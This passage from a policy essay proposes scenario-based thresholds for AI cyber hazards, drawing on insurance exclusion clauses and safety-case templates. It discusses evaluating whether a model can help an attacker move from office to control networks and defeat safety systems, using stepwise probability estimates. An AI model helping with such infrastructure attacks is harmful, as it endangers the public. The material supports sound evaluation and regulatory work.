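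The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* suggests that insurers could exclude Category 5 events by name instead of using pages of legal wording. AI laws could refer to a category in the same way, but only for decisions that can wait, because the centre's estimates can take weeks. It published its Jaguar Land Rover estimate at least seven weeks after the attack, on 22 October 2025, and Hallam (2025) covered it the same day in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*.

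The Lloyd's clauses are the closest existing match for a list with a qualifier. Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), a model clause from the underwriters' trade body, gives financial institutions, health services and utilities as examples of essential services. This exclusion applies only if the attack has a major detrimental impact on how the state functions, or on its security or defence, so disrupting an essential service isn't enough by itself. Drafters of AI rules could copy this structure, but they should replace "major detrimental impact" with a number.

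Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) describes a variant by the broker Marsh that tries to make the boundary clearer. In it, this exclusion doesn't apply if the attack affects only the customer or any one provider of essential services. That is attractive to insurance buyers, but it would be a mistake in an AI definition. If the rule counted only the provider the attackers hit, it would leave out an attack on a single supplier like Change Healthcare, whatever happened to the hospitals that relied on it.

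*State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) describes another group of clauses, whose criteria are a state's response by force and broad effects on infrastructure. Military retaliation is easier to observe than a "detrimental impact", but it depends on politics as well as harm, and it comes far too late to inform a decision about releasing a model.

All of these clauses cover only attacks by or for a state. A definition of AI hazards shouldn't copy that limit, since a criminal gang with a capable model could do the same damage.

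### The objection that nobody can forecast the harm

The main objection to consequence thresholds is that developers can't reliably predict what people will do with a model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for this reason in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They thought that linking test results to a numerical level of risk would suggest more precision than the science supported. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar concern.

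Two careful and honest evaluators can reach very different death estimates because small disagreements multiply. Suppose that each estimates how many people would try to misuse a model, how often it would turn a failed attempt into a successful one, how many people each attack would affect, and what share of them would die. If one evaluator's estimate is three times the other's at every step, their totals differ by a factor of 81. One might predict 10 deaths and the other 810, with California's threshold of 50 in between.

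This is a strong objection to a rule that requires a forecast of total harm. It is weaker against a rule that sets its scope by list and its tier by scenario, which would work as follows:

1. The list sets the minimum scope. Developers must consider attacks on every listed sector, and on any other target whose loss could do comparable harm.
2. Infrastructure experts write a few scenarios for each important kind of target and estimate the consequences. They might conclude, for example, that losing a certain type of grid control centre for three days in winter would kill more than 50 people.
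3. The developer tests whether the model could materially help an attacker carry out each scenario.
4. The model goes in the top tier if it could help with any scenario whose estimated consequences exceed the threshold.

The developer then doesn't have to predict how many people will attempt an attack. Someone still has to estimate what would happen if one succeeded, but people who understand power grids can do that without knowing anything about the model. They can also do it before a company has a product it wants to release, and several companies can use the same estimates.

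A clause based on this approach might read: "Developers must assess attacks on all listed sectors and on other targets whose loss could cause comparable harm. A model is in the top tier if it could materially help an attacker carry out an attack expected to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, cost more than $1 billion, or deprive 500,000 people of electricity, drinking water or hospital care for 24 hours."

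The scenario is a better basis for a severity tier than the sector, because attacks on the same sector can have very different consequences. In the British risk register, for example, the Cabinet Office bases its civil nuclear cyber risk on a controlled shutdown with a temporary loss of electricity. The Record contrasts this with a conventional attack, which in an extremely unlikely worst case could spread radioactive material beyond the nuclear site.

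Governments could help by supplying the scenarios. Ee and colleagues proposed that CISA assess how advanced AI affects the ten most vulnerable national critical functions, and repeat the assessment at least every one to two years. That would give developers a manageable set to start with, though any fixed set will omit some ways an attack could unfold.

### From a scenario to a test

Goemans and colleagues describe how a developer could connect a scenario to test results. Each of their risk models has an attacker, a way of causing harm, and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses an AI model to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators choose smaller tasks that require similar skills, then check whether someone using the model performs as well as a more skilled attacker would. The sector list helps identify the target in such a scenario.

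They recommend testing the easiest attacks first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be useful for harder ones. This was a sensible way to rule out weaker models as hazards, but it doesn't rule out a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can already find and exploit unknown flaws in browsers. It is still unclear whether such a model can complete the later steps of an attack on infrastructure.

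A test that stopped at the office network would put every capable model in the top tier, whatever the scenario. A better test would follow CISA's scale of how far an intruder has got. It would require the model to move from the office network to the control network, operate the machinery, defeat the safety systems and keep the service down long enough to cause the estimated harm.

Running the whole attack in one simulation may be too expensive. Testers could try each step separately, but they would have to judge how likely the model is to complete them all. Jackson and colleagues suggest estimating this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how uncertain events affect one another and assigns probabilities to them.

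In an invented example, an attacker using the model has a 50 per cent chance of getting into a utility's office network, then a 10 per cent chance of reaching the controls, and then a 20 per cent chance of keeping the power off for three days. The overall chance is 1 per cent. If a new test raises the chance of reaching the controls to 40 per cent, the overall chance becomes 4 per cent. An evaluator who disagrees with the result can point to the step that seems wrong. However, some of the probabilities would still be expert guesses. Jackson and colleagues also illustrated the method with phishing (tricking people with fake messages), which is much better documented than attacks on power grids.

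The word "materially" in the sample clause is as vague as the wording in many developers' thresholds. Jackson and colleagues report that some companies have tried numbers instead. Magic counts a model as dangerous if it makes finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. In an early framework, OpenAI suggested a twofold gain in productivity on important hacking tasks, but it later removed the figure for reasons that aren't public. A tenfold saving is easier to check than "material help", but neither number shows whether the attack would be catastrophic, so the scenario has to show that.

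Scenarios can also miss attacks that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues treat new kinds of attack separately, and propose that developers watch for them after release and revise their safety case. This only helps if the developer can still restrict the model. A company can't take back copies of published weights, so it needs a wider set of scenarios and more caution before publishing them.

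### Reporting first, grading later

Incident reporting can use the same division between scope and tier. A rule could require a developer to report any AI-assisted break-in at a listed organisation once the attacker reaches its control systems, before anyone knows how much harm will follow. Officials could then grade the incident by its actual or imminent consequences, using the same threshold as for models. Serious attacks outside the list would need their own reporting rule, or the authorities might not hear about an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover until the losses were obvious.

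American federal agencies already report in roughly this way. Under CISA's guidelines, civilian agencies must notify CISA within one hour after their security teams identify an incident. They give their best estimate of the effects and send corrections later. CISA returns a provisional severity rating within an hour of receiving the report. The rating can therefore rise later if a fault first reported as minor turns out to have stopped something that many other people depend on.
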